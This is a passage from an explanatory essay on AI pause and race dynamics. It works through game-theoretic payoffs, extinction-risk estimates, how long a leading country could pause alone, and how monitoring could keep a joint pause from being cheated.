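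Some of the harms on Bostrom's list come from bad timing. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* suggests starting with a one-month pause, which a leading country could plausibly manage alone without losing its lead. At the end of the month, the country could use better evidence and advice from more advanced AI to decide whether to extend the pause. But repeated extensions could make the pause permanent.

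Other harms on the list, such as empty compliance rules, recession and political extremism, have no specific remedy. Bostrom adds that even failed calls for a pause could do some good, for example by attracting money to safety research.

### Why a company or country may not wait

Jones's planner makes one decision for all of humanity, and so does Trammell and Aschenbrenner's. No company or government can do that.

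Suppose that two companies could each launch a powerful AI. The first to launch gains 10 and the other gains 2, but there is a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe that costs each of them 100. If neither launches, both get zero. A company that launches first can expect

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12.

A company that holds back while its rival launches can expect

0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 100 = −18.4.

A company that expects its rival to launch does better by launching first, although both would be better off if neither launched. It would suffer the same loss in a catastrophe whichever company launched first, so the size of that loss doesn't affect its choice. Raising the loss from 100 to 1,000 makes the race far worse for everyone without weakening either company's reason to launch first. Even if an accident convinced both companies that the risk was 50 percent, the advantage of launching first would only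 fall from 6.4 to 4, so each would still have a reason to do it.

With these payoffs, trust would be enough to stop the race, because a company that was sure its rival would hold back would do the same. Sharing the gains would also help. If each company received 6 regardless of which one launched, neither would gain by going first. The company that launches could also be made to pay for the risk it imposes on others. It would have to pay in advance, perhaps through a tax or compulsory insurance, because no court could collect damages after extinction.

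In *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, a student draft, Currie (2026) turns Jones's running-time model into a race between two teams. The losing team consumes 30 percent less than the winner, and the leader uses just enough AI to make overtaking too dangerous for the follower. With log utility and a head start equivalent to 1.8 years of AI use, the draft gives about 140 years of AI use and a 75 percent risk of extinction. But it leaves out the extra growth the follower would get by using more AI to overtake. The table includes that growth and adds the case of γ = 2.

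| Curvature γ | Years of AI, planner → race | Extinction risk, planner → race | Winner's expected wellbeing (no AI = 6), planner → race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 40 → 239 | 33% → 91% | 6.7 → 2.7 |
| 2 | 4.5 → 16 | 4% → 15% | 6.1 → 5.8 |

In both cases, even the winner would have been better off if nobody had used AI. A larger head start makes the race safer, because the follower would have to take more risk to overtake. With log utility, though, the leader would need a head start equivalent to about 29 years of AI use to be as cautious as Jones's planner. All these inputs are assumptions. For example, Currie based the loser's penalty partly on Japan's income 35 years after it lost the Second World War.

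The risk also depends on the number of competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which makes it more likely to win, and safety, which makes it less likely to cause a catastrophe. In the model, when the same total resources are spread across more firms, they put more into speed and the risk rises. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

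In their model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. They find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public developer can each help in some circumstances. Their results are theoretical and do not show how long a pause could last.

### How long can a leader wait alone?

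Gan does calculate how long a pause could last, using a leading country and a follower six months behind. He takes the lead and the follower's catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgments. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because there is less left to copy as the gap closes. If u is the ratio of the follower's progress from copying to its progress from its own research when the leader stops, then

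catch-up time / original lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u.

Without copying, the ratio is one and a six-month lead lasts six months. If copying provides about 80 percent of the follower's progress, u is 3.9 and the lead lasts 12 months. The leader could gain more time by improving security against theft or restricting the follower's access to chips.

In Gan's simulation, the risk of a global catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race at full speed. A 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers it to 29 percent, and a joint pause of the same length lowers it to 27 percent. Both figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other, perhaps through a defensive intervention.

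The leader could also slow down without stopping. In the simulation, the follower never overtakes if the leader keeps at least 0.9 percent of its compute in capability research. If the leader keeps only 0.5 percent there and puts a quarter of its compute into safety research, the follower can overtake after about 20 months. But slowing down also uses up the lead, which leaves less time for a pause later.

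Some domestic rules can make the leader safer while increasing the danger to the world. Gan finds that a monthly risk ceiling has this effect when the follower keeps racing, as does a rule requiring laboratories to use older models for their research. Both rules slow the leader mainly near the end of the race, when the follower can catch up at a dangerously high level of capability. Rules that reserve a minimum share of compute for customers and safety spread the delay more evenly.

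### How long would an agreement hold?

If both countries stop, the gap between them stays the same and the pause can last longer. In Gan's simulation, almost all the benefit of a 24-month joint pause depends on what happens after the first country finishes development. The risk falls to 7 percent if that country ends the danger from the other, but it is 79 percent if the other completes its own development with weaker safety research.

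Each country would also be tempted to cheat on a pause. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances and succeeds, it gets 3.2 and the country left waiting gets 0.6. Without monitoring, each does better by advancing, whatever the other does. A joint pause would give each country 1.5 more than a race, so each would pay at most 1.5 for monitoring.

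Monitoring does not have to catch every cheat. If the other country discovers a secret advance in time, it restarts its own programme, and both countries get the race payoff of 1.0. A 32 percent chance of discovery is enough to remove the temptation, because

0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5.

A country that cheated anyway would succeed about two thirds of the time. Reducing that success rate to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either country would pay for.

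As compute grows during the pause, a follower's secret programme can catch up faster. It needs 12 months at the start, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years. Inspectors then have less time to discover cheating, so monitoring must become more intensive and expensive. Once catching up takes less than 6.9 months, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. The table shows when this happens in Gan's example, which assumes inspectors always have 12 months to catch cheating by the leader.

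| Conditions | How long a joint pause can hold |
|---|---|
| Gan's standard assumptions | 18.9 months |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | not at all |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | not at all |

The last result follows because a follower with equal compute could catch up in 4.4 months from the start. Plan A calls for a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040, and no agreement in the table would last that long. If the two countries also froze their total compute, catch-up time would stop shrinking, and there would be no sudden jump when the pause ended.

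Gan acknowledges that he has no evidence to guide the values he gives to national survival and strategic control, so his exact figures in months mean little. He also leaves out the security risk of letting a rival's inspectors into data centres. Even when an agreement is possible, racing is also a stable outcome, because neither country wants to stop if it expects the other to continue.

The 18.9-month limit also assumes that a temporary lead gives a lasting advantage. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheated throughout a 36-month pause would overtake the paused leader. But the leader would still reach the final system first, less than four months after restarting, because its research is much faster. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would have little reason to cheat, and inspectors would mainly need to watch the leader.
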